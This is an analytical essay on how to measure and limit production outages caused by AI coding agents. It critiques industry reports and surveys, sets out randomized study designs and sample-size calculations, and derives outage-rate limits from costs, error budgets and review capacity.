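Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of records from more than 4,000 teams' code repositories, incident trackers and other work software. For each team, the researchers compared the two quarters when the fewest developers used AI with the two quarters when the most did.

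| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |
| Lines changed per pull request | +51.3% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Large features completed per developer | +66.2% |

The two incident figures don't fit with the figure for merged pull requests. If monthly incidents rose to 1.579 times their earlier level and incidents per pull request rose to 3.427 times theirs, the number of pull requests must have fallen to 1.579 ÷ 3.427 = 0.46 of its earlier level. But the number merged per developer rose by 16.2%. All these figures could be true only if about 60% of the developers had left, and the report doesn't mention such a loss.

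The bug figures suggest that incidents per pull request is the faulty measure. Bugs per developer rose 54% and bugs per pull request rose 28.7%, so pull requests per developer must have risen about 20% (1.54 ÷ 1.287 ≈ 1.20), which is close to the 16.2% that Faros reports.

The methodology doesn't explain the mismatch. One possible reason is that the figures come from different companies, since Faros AI included any measure with data from at least six companies.

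Another is the way Faros combined its teams' results. It calculated a percentage change for each team, and averaging such changes can give a misleading overall figure. Suppose two teams each have 10 incidents and 100 pull requests in the low period, and 10 incidents again in the high period. One team's pull requests fall to 20 and the other's rise to 180. Incidents per pull request rise 400% in the first team and fall 44% in the second, for an average rise of 178%, even though the teams' combined incidents and pull requests haven't changed. Faros doesn't state whether it averaged the changes, so this is only a guess.

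If the number of developers stayed the same, the other figures, 57.9% more incidents and 16.2% more pull requests, imply roughly 36% more incidents per pull request. Because pull requests also got longer, incidents per changed line would fall by about 10%. Incidents per large feature would fall by 5%. These estimates may mix different companies, but they show that the tripling depends on one doubtful figure, and that whether the incident rate rises or falls depends on whether it is measured per pull request, changed line or large feature.

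The 57.9% rise in monthly incidents doesn't have this problem, but it may not be due to AI. AI use grew throughout the period, so a team's high-use quarters usually came after its low-use ones. Anything else that changed over those two years could have raised the number of incidents, and the study has no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed low.

Faros AI also required each measure to have a statistically significant rank correlation with AI use. This doesn't solve the problem, because if AI use and incidents both rise every quarter, their ranks match perfectly whatever caused the incidents. The rule also removes measures with no clear link to AI use, which makes the published results look more uniform than the full set.

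AI agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in the Faros data, so the study provides almost no evidence about autonomous changes. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started over 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Much of the gap between the Faros and GitHub figures may come from definitions, since Faros counts only pull requests that an agent opened without a person starting the work. Faros warns that removing people from the process would put far more pressure on every measure, but has no data to test this.

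Faros sells software for monitoring and controlling AI coding, and its recommendations include giving agents the kind of guardrails and context it offers. It concludes that the incidents are "an authoring problem, not a review problem". The data can't support that conclusion, because they don't show who or what wrote the changes that caused the incidents.

### Surveys of companies with at least one incident

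Stokel-Walker reports that 81% of the 300 engineering leaders surveyed by Undo said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox* reports that, in a survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders, 89% of organisations had at least one AI-related production incident. Among companies with more than 10,000 employees, 40% had an outage caused by AI-generated code. Qodo sells AI code review, so like Undo it benefits if companies worry about faulty AI code.

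These percentages aren't outage rates. If each change has the same chance p of causing an incident and a company ships n changes, then:

chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Meta's average of about two outages per thousand changes, a company that shipped 830 changes in six months would have an 81% chance of at least one outage. A large company can ship that many changes in a few days.

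The 81% could therefore reflect very different incident rates. It would imply about 1.7 incidents per thousand changes if every company in Undo's survey had shipped 1,000 AI changes, but only a hundredth of that rate if each had shipped 100,000.

Company size has a similar effect on Qodo's results. The largest companies, which Qodo describes as the most exposed, were the most likely to have had an outage from AI code. This could be because they ship more changes. If a small company has a 10% chance of such an outage, a company that ships ten times as many changes of the same quality has a 65% chance.

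Neither set of published results includes a human comparison. Large companies with complex, critical software probably have at least one incident linked to human-written code in almost any six months, so the human figure could well be higher than 81%. The wording is also loose enough that a leader could count an incident as "linked" to AI tools because an engineer followed bad advice from a chatbot, which meets only the middle definition of an AI-caused outage.

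The surveys are still reasonable evidence that AI-related incidents are common.

### CircleCI's failed builds

CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for other companies. Its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) analysed more than 28 million runs from September 2025. On the main branch, the shared version of the code that teams normally release from, 70.8% of runs succeeded, the lowest share in over five years. The typical team took 72 minutes to recover from a failed run on any branch, 13% longer than a year earlier.

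CircleCI blames AI-generated code for the low success rate, but its data don't record whether AI wrote each change. A failed run often means that a test caught a fault before release, and some runs fail because of an unreliable test or a network problem. A low success rate could therefore go with more outages or with fewer.

The decline has since reversed. A second-quarter update to CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* put the success rate at 76.7%. In October, *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reported that success rates had recovered from their low and that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. Agents' share of pull requests on GitHub more than doubled between March and September, so if AI code had caused the low success rate and hadn't improved, the rate should have kept falling. Better models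 or better habits could explain the recovery, or AI may not have been the main cause of the low rate.

CircleCI also cites its busiest 5% of teams, whose main-branch activity grew 26%, as proof that companies can handle the extra code. Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, notes that this group's average run lasted six seconds. That is hardly long enough to test anything substantial, so these teams are weak evidence that others could safely ship more. CircleCI sells the testing it recommends, and its report, *The new reality of software delivery* (2026), names the consultancy Thoughtworks as its sponsor.

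### Why a team's outage rate doesn't reveal its AI's outage rate

Even perfect outage counts for every team wouldn't show whether AI or people cause more outages per change. A team's rate combines the two:

team's outage rate = s × a + (1 − s) × h

Here s is the share of changes that AI wrote, a is the outage rate of those changes, and h is the outage rate of human-written changes. Suppose one team uses little AI and runs a stable service, while another uses a lot of AI and runs a fragile one.

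| Team | Human changes | AI changes | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little AI, stable service | 18 outages in 9,000 (2 per thousand) | 1 outage in 1,000 (1 per thousand) | 19 outages in 10,000 (1.9 per thousand) |
| Much AI, fragile service | 12 outages in 2,000 (6 per thousand) | 24 outages in 8,000 (3 per thousand) | 36 outages in 10,000 (3.6 per thousand) |

In both teams, AI changes cause half as many outages per change as human ones. But a researcher who saw only each team's total outage rate and share of AI code would find that the team with more AI had nearly twice the outage rate. Solving the formula for a and h would give 4.1 outages per thousand AI changes and 1.7 per thousand human ones, so AI changes would look about 2.5 times as risky as human ones.

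The calculation fails because it assumes that a and h are the same in both teams. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. The same mistake can also make AI look safer than it is, for example if the best-run teams adopt AI first. Following each team over time, as Faros did, removes the effect of permanent differences between teams, but a and h can still change from one quarter to the next.

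### Other explanations for the extra incidents

Several things besides faulty AI code could produce the pattern that DORA and Faros found. Larger changes and overloaded reviewers are side effects of AI use, so a company should count them as drawbacks of adopting AI even if AI writes code as well as people do. Layoffs, better reporting and fast growth could raise the number of recorded incidents even without AI.

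**Larger changes.** Pull requests in the Faros data grew by about half. If risk grows with size as it did in the old telephone-switch study, that would cause about 19% more incidents per pull request, or roughly half of the 36% increase estimated above. Faros AI has left this question for a later edition. If size explains the increase, most of it should disappear when researchers compare pull requests of similar length.

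**Overloaded reviewers.** In the same data, the median time that pull requests spent in review rose 441.5%, and 31.3% more were merged without review. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that monthly merged changes at the music service more than doubled and that the company re-examined its reliability controls. If tired or hurried reviewers are the problem, human-written changes should also have started to cause more incidents. If incidents rose only for AI-written changes on similar work, the code itself is the more likely cause.

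**Layoffs and pressure.** Many companies introduced AI while cutting staff and expecting more from those who stayed. Scientific American cites a study of more than 500 developers by Multitudes, which sells tools for tracking engineering work. Developers merged 27.2% more pull requests but also made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours. People who are overworked may make more mistakes with or without AI. If overwork contributes to incidents, they should also have risen on teams that lost staff but didn't use more AI, so studying those teams would help show how much overwork matters.

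A company worried about AI may start recording incidents that it used to ignore. Minor incidents would then increase much more than complete outages, which are hard to overlook. The Faros totals can't be used to test this because they don't separate incidents by severity.

Fast-growing companies may adopt AI early and also have more outages because their traffic is rising. *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* (Smith, 2026) describes five GitHub outages linked to rapid growth in Copilot and in GitHub's automation service, Actions. Demand for AI contributed to those outages, but that doesn't mean AI wrote faulty code. Separating incidents caused by changes from those caused by a lack of capacity would show how much of the increase in outages came from growth.

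Causation could also run the other way, if teams with unreliable software turn to AI to clear a backlog of repairs. In that case, their incidents should have started rising before their AI use did. Faros could check this with the quarterly records it already has.

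## How would a fair comparison be run, and how much data would it need?

A large company could rule out most of these explanations by assigning each task at random to an agent or a person. Layoffs, traffic growth and changes in incident reporting would then affect both groups about equally, and neither group would get easier tasks except by chance. But outages are rare, so the company might need tens of thousands of changes to detect even a doubling of the outage rate.

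### Assigning tasks at random

The study could work like this:

1. The company writes down what counts as an outage, which outages count against an author, how long it will follow each change and how it will analyse the results. It doesn't alter these rules after seeing any data.
2. Managers write the tasks and remove any that they wouldn't give to both an agent and a person. A computer then assigns the rest at random, separately for each service and level of predicted risk, so that both groups get a similar mix.
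3. Both groups' changes go through the same tests, code review and gradual release, with the same automatic rollback. People may use AI tools, but they write or closely direct each change.
4. After an outage, reviewers who don't know who wrote any of the changes identify the one that caused it.
5. Each outage counts against the group that originally received the task.

Managers have to choose the tasks before the computer assigns them. Otherwise, a manager who saw a delicate task go to an agent could withdraw it, and the agents would be left with safer work.

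Incident reviewers should see only the code, without the author's name or the commit message, because agents tend to write much longer messages than people and the length could reveal the author. The company can then ask reviewers to guess whether an agent or a person wrote each change. If half the changes came from each and the reviewers are right about half the time, the author was well hidden.

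Because both groups face the same checks, this design compares authors. It doesn't measure the outage rate of autonomous changes, since a person still approves every change. To measure that, the company could add a third group in which agents' changes skip human approval but go through every other check. Comparing the two agent groups would show how many outages human approval prevents. The third group would need about as many changes as each of the others.

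Counting outages by original assignment matters because agents don't finish every task. Suppose a company assigns 10,000 tasks to agents and 10,000 to people. The agents give up on their hardest 2,000, which the company then passes to people.

| Tasks | Number | Outages | Outages per thousand tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to agents and finished by them | 8,000 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Assigned to agents and finished by people | 2,000 | 8 | 4.0 |
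| All tasks assigned to agents | 10,000 | 16 | 1.6 |
| All tasks assigned to people | 10,000 | 14 | 1.4 |

Giving the work to agents first led to slightly more outages than giving it to people. If the company left the abandoned tasks out of the comparison, the agents would seem to cause fewer outages (1.0 per thousand, against 1.4 for people).

Some tasks will never be finished. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, the registered plan for an experiment at a partner firm, gives a task with no submission a score of zero. That works for a measure of performance, but zero is the best possible score in a count of outages, and an agent that abandoned every task would get it. The company should therefore publish each group's task completion rate alongside its outage rate.

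### Developers who don't want to work without AI

Developers can undermine random assignment by refusing to take part or holding back tasks, as many did in METR's experiment on programming speed. One told METR that they avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in METR's earlier study wrote that they hadn't wanted to risk having to do important or daunting tasks without AI. A study of outages needs to include those tasks, because they may well be the ones most likely to take down a service.

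The remaining data couldn't even show whether AI made developers faster. Developers who returned from the earlier study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Some developers also said the quality of their work, including how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. METR saw this as a complication in measuring speed, but in a study of outages it would be part of the effect being measured.

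Unlike METR, a company can take tasks from its own queue instead of asking developers to volunteer them, and it can let the human group use AI tools. Some engineers might still hand a whole task to an agent when they are supposed to direct the work. If agents caused two outages per thousand changes and people caused one, handing a fifth of the human group's tasks to agents would raise that group's rate to 1.2 and lower the measured ratio from 2 to about 1.7. The company could use logs from the coding tools to measure how often this happened.

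METR has considered assigning AI by developer instead of by task. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the study would be less able to detect differences. METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants worked on speeding up a script that trains a model, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

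This design avoids both problems, because nobody chooses the task or has to work without AI. A company could also use it to check whether a new model causes more outages than the one it replaces. But the company would still need a human group to find out whether either model is as safe as its engineers.

### How many changes the study needs

The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of changes needed in each group:

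n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the people's outage rate per change and p₂ is the agents'. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called its power. For simplicity, the formula treats each task as one change and each change as independent of the others.

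If people cause 1 outage in 1,000 changes and agents cause 2, the study needs about 23,500 changes per group.

A company that wants to replace people with agents may need to show something harder, that agents are not much worse. For that, it first chooses the largest increase it would accept, d, and then uses:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

This assumes that both groups have the same true rate, p. The 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test is for a difference in only one direction. With a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a limit of 20% more outages, d is 0.0002 and each group needs about 309,000 changes.

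| Aim | People's rate | Changes per group | Outages to expect in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a doubling | 1 in 20 | 430 | 65 |
| Detect a doubling | 2 in 1,000 | 11,700 | 70 |
| Detect a doubling | 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 70 |
| Detect a 50% increase | 1 in 1,000 | 78,400 | 196 |
| Detect a doubling | 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 71 |
| Show that agents are at most 20% worse | 1 in 1,000 | 309,000 | 618 |

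Detecting a doubling of the outage rate takes about 70 outages, whether outages are common or rare. A company that doesn't know its outage rate could therefore run the comparison until it has seen about 70 outages, instead of setting the number of changes in advance.

The rate of 1 in 20 is roughly what Kurup reports for incidents at Prime Video, and 2 in 1,000 is roughly what Liu and colleagues report for outages at Meta. Meta makes so many changes that a study there could be quick. If it enrolled 300 tasks a day, it would have enough data to detect a doubling of the outage rate after 78 days. Showing that agents are at most 20% worse would take about 154,000 changes per group at Meta's outage rate, or nearly three years at the same enrollment. A company that ships 50 changes a week and has 1 outage per 1,000 changes would need 18 years to detect even a doubling.

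A finding of no significant difference doesn't show that the two groups have equal outage rates. If agents and people each had 23 outages in 23,500 changes, the 95% confidence interval for the agents' rate relative to the people's would run from about 44% lower to 78% higher.

The company will want to check the results along the way, in case agents are doing serious damage. But if it tests for a difference five times at equal intervals, using the 5% standard each time, its chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. It should plan the checks in advance and require stronger evidence than the 5% standard at each one.

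### What zero outages can show

If a group has no outages at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its true rate:

upper limit (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ number of changes

The rule comes from the chance of seeing no outages in n changes, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one outage. A clean record over 3,000 changes supports a claim of fewer than 1 outage per 1,000 changes, and a claim of fewer than 1 per 100,000 requires a clean record over 300,000. If one outage occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7.

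By this rule, how much Meta's 60-day test for RACER task types can show depends heavily on the number of changes. At 10 changes a day, the lowest limit Adams and colleagues give, 60 clean days would show only that the rate is probably below 5 per thousand, which is more than twice Meta's average. At 2,000 a day, the highest limit, they would show that the rate is probably below 0.025 per thousand.

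An agent's true outage rate must also be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true rate of 1 outage per 1,000 changes would get through 3,000 changes without an outage only 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 1 per 10,000 would do so 74% of the time.

### Differences between services

Changes to the same service tend to have similar risks, so a thousand changes to one fragile service provide less information than a thousand spread across many services. The company can remove most of this problem by randomly assigning tasks within each service to agents or people, so that both groups work on the same fragile code. The analysis should then compare the groups within each service and combine the results.

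If the company assigns whole services to agents or people, it has to multiply the number of changes by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of changes per service, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes are within a service, from 0 (no more alike than outcomes in different services) to 1 (identical). If the services' outage rates have a mean and standard deviation of 1 in 1,000, ρ is about 0.001. The 23,500 changes needed per group then rise to about 34,500 with 470 changes per service, and to about 134,000 with 4,700 per service. Including many services is therefore better than collecting more changes from a few.

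One advantage of assigning whole services to either agents or people is that one group's changes are less likely to affect the other's outage rate. When they share a service, an agent might leave confusing code that makes a person's next change fail, and the outage would count against the person. Agents' changes might also leave reviewers less time for human changes.

A compromise is to assign tasks at random within each service and also randomize the agents' share of them, for example 20% in some services and 80% in others. If people's changes cause more outages in services where agents do most of the work, the agents are probably affecting people's changes. The main comparison still needs fewer changes than it would if whole services were assigned to either agents or people.

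A company that won't let a computer choose who does each task could instead introduce agents to different teams at different times, then compare each team's change in outages with that of teams still waiting. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used differences in when 718 firms adopted AI to study productivity, and found that coding agents increased coding productivity but also lengthened reviews. Those firms chose when to adopt AI, so their timing could be related to other changes in the business. A single company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing the order in which its teams get agents.

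### Latent defects and new models

Some latent defects, like Microsoft's, will surface only after a 90-day follow-up ends. The ratio between the groups will still be right if the same share of each group's outages appears after that, but agents might leave more or fewer latent defects than people. The company should therefore publish a main result at 90 days and update it after a year. It could also run both groups' code under unusually heavy load in a test system, which might reveal some latent defects sooner.

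Some changes made late in the study won't have been live for the full window. The company can leave them out or apply the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each change for as long as the company has watched it. Suppose 10,000 changes have been live for at least 30 days and caused 10 outages in their first 30 days. Half of the changes have been live for 90 days, and that half caused 3 more outages after day 30. Dividing all 13 outages by 10,000 gives 1.3 per thousand, which is too low because the other half haven't been live for 90 days. The Kaplan–Meier method adds 10 ÷ 10,000 to roughly 3 ÷ 5,000, which gives about 1.6 per thousand.

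Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used both methods to count follow-up fixes. The Kaplan–Meier estimates were 4.5% for agents and 2.6% for people, somewhat higher than the rates among changes with a full 30 days of follow-up. Kaplan–Meier assumes that recent changes are like older ones, which may be wrong when the agents are changing.

New models can arrive much faster than the results of a comparison. METR published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September (METR, 2026) and one of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. A code change written on 1 September would still have had 69 days of a 90-day follow-up left when the second evaluation was published.

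The study would be more useful if the agent group used whichever model the company prefers at the time and the company recorded the version behind each change. It would then measure a policy of using up-to-date agents, which is closer to the decision the company faces. If the company kept using one model until the study ended, the results might describe a model that nobody uses any more.

The drawback is that the company will learn little from the study about any one model. If four models each wrote a quarter of the agents' 23,500 changes, and the company compared each model's changes with human changes from the same months, it could reliably detect only a model with more than three times the human outage rate. An average over all four could hide a high outage rate in one of them.

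### Reverts, canary failures and replayed incidents

Companies that can't wait for 70 outages could count a more common event instead, but that may give the wrong answer. For example, build failures and reverts gave opposite results in the Google study by Tran and colleagues.

Canary failures, which show up in the first stage of a gradual release, are probably the best substitute in routine work. They reflect real traffic, and monitoring software can record them without data on who wrote the code, but they miss latent defects.

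Replaying past incidents provides evidence faster. The company restores its code to how it was just before an incident, gives the original task to agents and to people who don't know what happened, and checks whether their solutions contain the fault. If people repeated the fault in 30% of attempts and agents in 50%, about 90 attempts per group would be enough to detect the difference, provided they covered many different incidents.

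The people must be new to the task. Comparing agents with the original authors would be unfair, because the company selected tasks on which those authors had failed. The agents shouldn't have access to the later repair or the incident report. Replays of human incidents test whether agents repeat people's mistakes, but may miss mistakes that only agents make, so replaying incidents caused by agents as well would help.

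A company can test a substitute in three ways before relying on it:

- It can check whether outages are concentrated among the changes that the substitute flags. Abreu and colleagues did this for Meta's early risk model. The riskiest 5% of changes included 18.7% of those that caused serious incidents, and the riskiest half included 84.6%.
- It can check whether the link is equally strong for agents and people. Suppose agents have 20 canary failures per thousand changes and people have 10, but there is one outage for every 40 of the agents' canary failures and one for every 20 of the people's. Both groups then cause 0.5 outages per thousand changes, even though agents have twice as many canary failures.
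- It can look at earlier comparisons, such as trials of new review rules, and see whether differences in the substitute matched differences in outages. Meta's RADAR is one such comparison, and reverts correctly showed which group had fewer incidents but greatly understated the gap.

The second test is the most important. It is also the hardest to run, because it needs a fair number of outages caused by agents. Until a company has had that many, a rise in canary failures is a good reason to slow down, but a low number of canary failures doesn't prove that agents are safe.

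Safety researchers face a similar problem with self-driving cars, because serious crashes are rare. (Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, compares AI agents to self-driving cars in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.) Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports several outcomes. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles with about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. It also counts crashes in which an airbag deployed, which are more frequent and can be identified without a judgment call. These were 82% less common than expected.

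Such counts are useful only if the definitions match. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined 736 reported crashes of self-driving cars from several companies. The researchers judged that only 22% were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. By that standard, they found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The cars would have looked far worse if the study had counted every scrape the companies had to report. A study of outages could count automatic rollbacks the way crash studies count airbag deployments, provided the same software triggers them at the same threshold for agents and people.

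## At what outage rate does automation stop being usable?

The outage rate at which a company should stop automating depends on the service. An agent that causes one outage per thousand changes might save money on an internal reporting tool but lose a lot of money on a payment system. Four factors each limit the acceptable rate: what an outage costs, how much downtime the service can have, how much time engineers can spend on agents' work, and whether anyone can undo the harm. A company needs its agents to stay within all four limits, and the strictest one differs from service to service.

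### The break-even rate

Automating a change pays if it saves more than the extra outages cost on average:

highest acceptable increase in outage probability = saving per change ÷ cost of an outage

The saving per change is what remains after the company pays for the model and for people's time directing and reviewing it. If that saving is $200 and an outage costs $100,000, the company can accept an increase in the outage rate of up to 200 ÷ 100,000, or 0.2 percentage points. If people cause 1 outage per thousand changes, agents could then cause up to 3. If an outage costs $10 million, the limit on the increase is 0.002 percentage points, or one extra outage per 50,000 changes.

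In the survey behind Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026), 57% of respondents said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000, and one in five said it cost more than $1 million. These figures include power and network failures and exclude minor outages, so the average outage from a code change probably costs less.

The formula requires the average cost of an outage, which can be far higher than the typical cost. If 99 outages cost $10,000 each and one costs $10 million, the average is about $110,000. A company that used the typical $10,000 would accept an increase of 2 percentage points, when the correct limit is about 0.18 percentage points.

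It also assumes that outages caused by agents cost as much as those caused by people. Suppose both cause 1 outage per thousand changes, but an outage costs $100,000 when a person causes it and $400,000 when an agent does. Agents then add $300 to the expected cost of each change, which is more than the $200 saving even though the outage rates are equal. For work that nobody would do without AI, the company should compare the full expected cost of outages with the value of the work.

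A very low limit is also hard to check. If the human rate is 2 outages per thousand changes, showing that agents stay within 0.2 percentage points of it would take about 6,200 changes per group, and showing that they stay within 0.002 points would take about 62 million. A company facing $10 million outages would do better to reduce the cost of each outage, for example by releasing changes gradually.

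### DORA's return-on-investment model

DORA's 2026 calculator applies similar reasoning to a whole company. With its sample rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6%, the first-year results are:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Time saved (12.5% of the working time of 500 staff) | $11,000,000 |
| Revenue from six extra features | $990,000 |
| Extra downtime | −$344,000 |
| Tools, infrastructure and training | −$5,065,000 |
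| Work lost while staff learn to use AI | −$3,300,000 |
| Net benefit | $3,281,000 |

The net benefit is a 39% return on investment, and the extra downtime barely affects it. If every other input stayed the same, the benefit would disappear only at a failure rate of about 20.6%, four times the starting rate.

That limit is so high because the imaginary company has 500 technical staff but deploys only about once a week. If it deployed ten times as often, or if an hour of downtime cost $1 million instead of $100,000, it would break even at a failure rate of about 6.1%, just above the 6% that DORA assumes.

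The amount of time saved matters even more. If AI saved each person half an hour a day instead of an hour, the company would lose money in the first year even if no deployment ever failed. DORA counts the time saved as avoided hiring, so the $11 million isn't cash. A company that had no plans to hire would get more work done but wouldn't spend less. DORA also counts the revenue from extra features, which partly come from the same hours.

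Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. DORA assumes every failed deployment causes four hours of downtime, though a quick rollback would fix many of them, and the $3.3 million loss from learning shouldn't recur every year. DORA calls the result a high-uncertainty estimate and suggests trying a conservative scenario, for example with 80% of the value and 150% of the costs. For the sample company, that scenario turns the $3.3 million gain into a $3.2 million loss. The calculator is a useful template for a company with its own figures, but neither 6% nor 20.6% is a safe limit for other companies.

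### Error budgets

A service can use up its permitted downtime long before its outages become unprofitable. In the system that Google's *Embracing Risk* describes, product managers set a target for how reliable a service should be, and the error budget is the remainder:

error budget = 1 − availability target

A target of 99.9% leaves 0.1%, which Google's *Availability Table* converts to 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. The limit for changes is then:

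highest outage rate per change = minutes in the budget ÷ (number of changes × minutes per outage)

If outages last 30 minutes and 0.1% of changes cause one, 1,000 changes a month use 30 minutes of the 43.2-minute downtime budget. At the same rate, 3,000 changes use 90 minutes, more than twice the budget. To stay within it at that volume, the outage rate has to fall below 43.2 ÷ (3,000 × 30), or 0.048%. Agents that cause no more outages per change than people do can therefore still be unusable at the volume the company wants.

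In practice, the limit should be lower still, because Google also counts network and data centre failures against the budget. Google estimates that changes cause about 70% of outages. If they also cause 70% of the downtime, they can account for only about 30 of the 43.2 minutes, and the limit falls to 0.034%.

Outages also don't arrive evenly. At a rate of 0.048%, the company should expect an average of 1.44 outages a month, but two 30-minute outages exceed the budget. If outages occur independently, two or more will occur in about 42% of months. To keep the risk of exceeding the budget to 5%, the company would need a rate of about 0.012%, a quarter of the simple limit.

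Releasing changes gradually raises the limit. Google usually measures availability by the share of requests that succeed, so a fault that breaks a tenth of requests for 30 minutes counts the same as a full outage of 3 minutes. If the company caught every bad release while it affected only a tenth of requests, the simple limit would rise tenfold, to 0.48%. Improving the release system might be easier than getting the agents to make a tenth as many bad changes.

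*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets rules for the team behind an imaginary mobile game. If the service has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems. The team must work on reliability if its own code caused this, but may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network failure.

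Agents make such a freeze harder to manage. Google Cloud (2018) warns that when developers keep writing code during a freeze, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows. Agents producing 3,000 changes a month would have about 1,400 waiting after two weeks, so the company should pause or slow the agents as well as the releases. Exempting security fixes also weakens the freeze, because a service with hundreds of AI-discovered flaws to patch could keep changing and breaking throughout.

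Services also need different budgets. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower availability target for the site than for its business products, because YouTube was growing quickly and new features mattered more than availability. A target of 99.99% allows 4.3 minutes of downtime a month, so one full 30-minute outage would use nearly seven months' budget. For mature services with even higher targets, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends resetting the budget quarterly instead of monthly.

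Google treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum, because beating it by a wide margin wastes chances to improve the product. By that reasoning, a team that regularly has some of its error budget (the downtime its target allows) left over could let its agents do more. But people's changes use the same budget, so exceeding it doesn't by itself show that the agents are at fault.

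### Time spent on review and repair

Automation also stops being useful when people spend all the time it saves on checking and fixing the results:

hours saved per change = hours to write it by hand − hours to direct and review the agent − (share of changes needing repair × hours per repair)

If a person would need three hours to write a change, and directing and reviewing the agent takes one hour, the agent saves two hours per change. If each repair takes ten hours, that saving falls to zero when 20% of changes need repair.

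Outages alone would rarely reach this limit. If each outage takes 40 hours of engineers' time, outages would use up the remaining two hours per change only if 5% of changes caused one. At Meta's average of about two outages per thousand changes, outages would take about five minutes per change. Most teams would therefore run out of time because of routine reviews and small repairs.

A team can also run out of review capacity even if every change saves time. If its engineers can review 40 changes a day and the agents submit 50, the backlog grows by 10 a day, however good the code is. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) reports that at Google Cloud's Office of the CTO, the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

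Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* links high AI use with 98% more merged pull requests per developer and 91% more time in review, based on the 2025 edition of the company's data. In the 2026 edition, the increases were 16.2% and 441%. A growing shortage of reviewers could produce this pattern, but the two editions may have covered different companies.

One response is to stop reviewing every line of code. In *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's plans for reliability engineering, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues argue that engineers can't review four to ten times as much code line by line, and that tired reviewers will approve changes without really checking them. They want engineers to review designs and specifications, while one agent writes the code and a separate one writes the tests. This would save reviewers a lot of time, but it would make safety depend more on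 the tests, and the paper doesn't report outage rates for code checked this way.

More changes can also make repairs slower. If dozens of changes have gone live since the faulty one, restoring the old version may also remove bug fixes and security patches. If this made outages last an hour instead of 30 minutes, the error-budget limit at 3,000 changes a month would halve to 0.024%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose remedies including switches that turn off one feature at a time and agents that quickly write a targeted fix.

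AI can also shorten outages. In Google's controlled comparisons, giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause reduced the average time to contain an incident by 10%. Dashboards that automatically gather evidence reduced it by about 44% for the incidents they support. If all 30-minute outages shrank by 44%, the limit at 3,000 changes would rise from 0.048% to 0.086%. These are Google's own results with its own tools, so another company might gain less.

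Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, seems to have stayed within its capacity so far. Fong-Jones (2026) reports in *30 to 70 PRs a day* that merged pull requests on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, with one to three reverts or reworks a day and no automatic approvals. The company deploys 12 to 14 times a day, so a fix can usually go out within an hour.

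Testing speed also limits how much AI helps. In Fong-Jones's example, AI cuts an hour of coding to five minutes, but the automated tests still take 15 minutes. The whole process is therefore less than four times faster, even though coding is 12 times faster.

Fong-Jones is cautious about the Honeycomb figures, which describe peak days and coincide with other changes at the company. She would rather measure rework over six months. This measure is a better test of capacity because repairs to today's code may not happen for months.

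### Harm that savings can't offset

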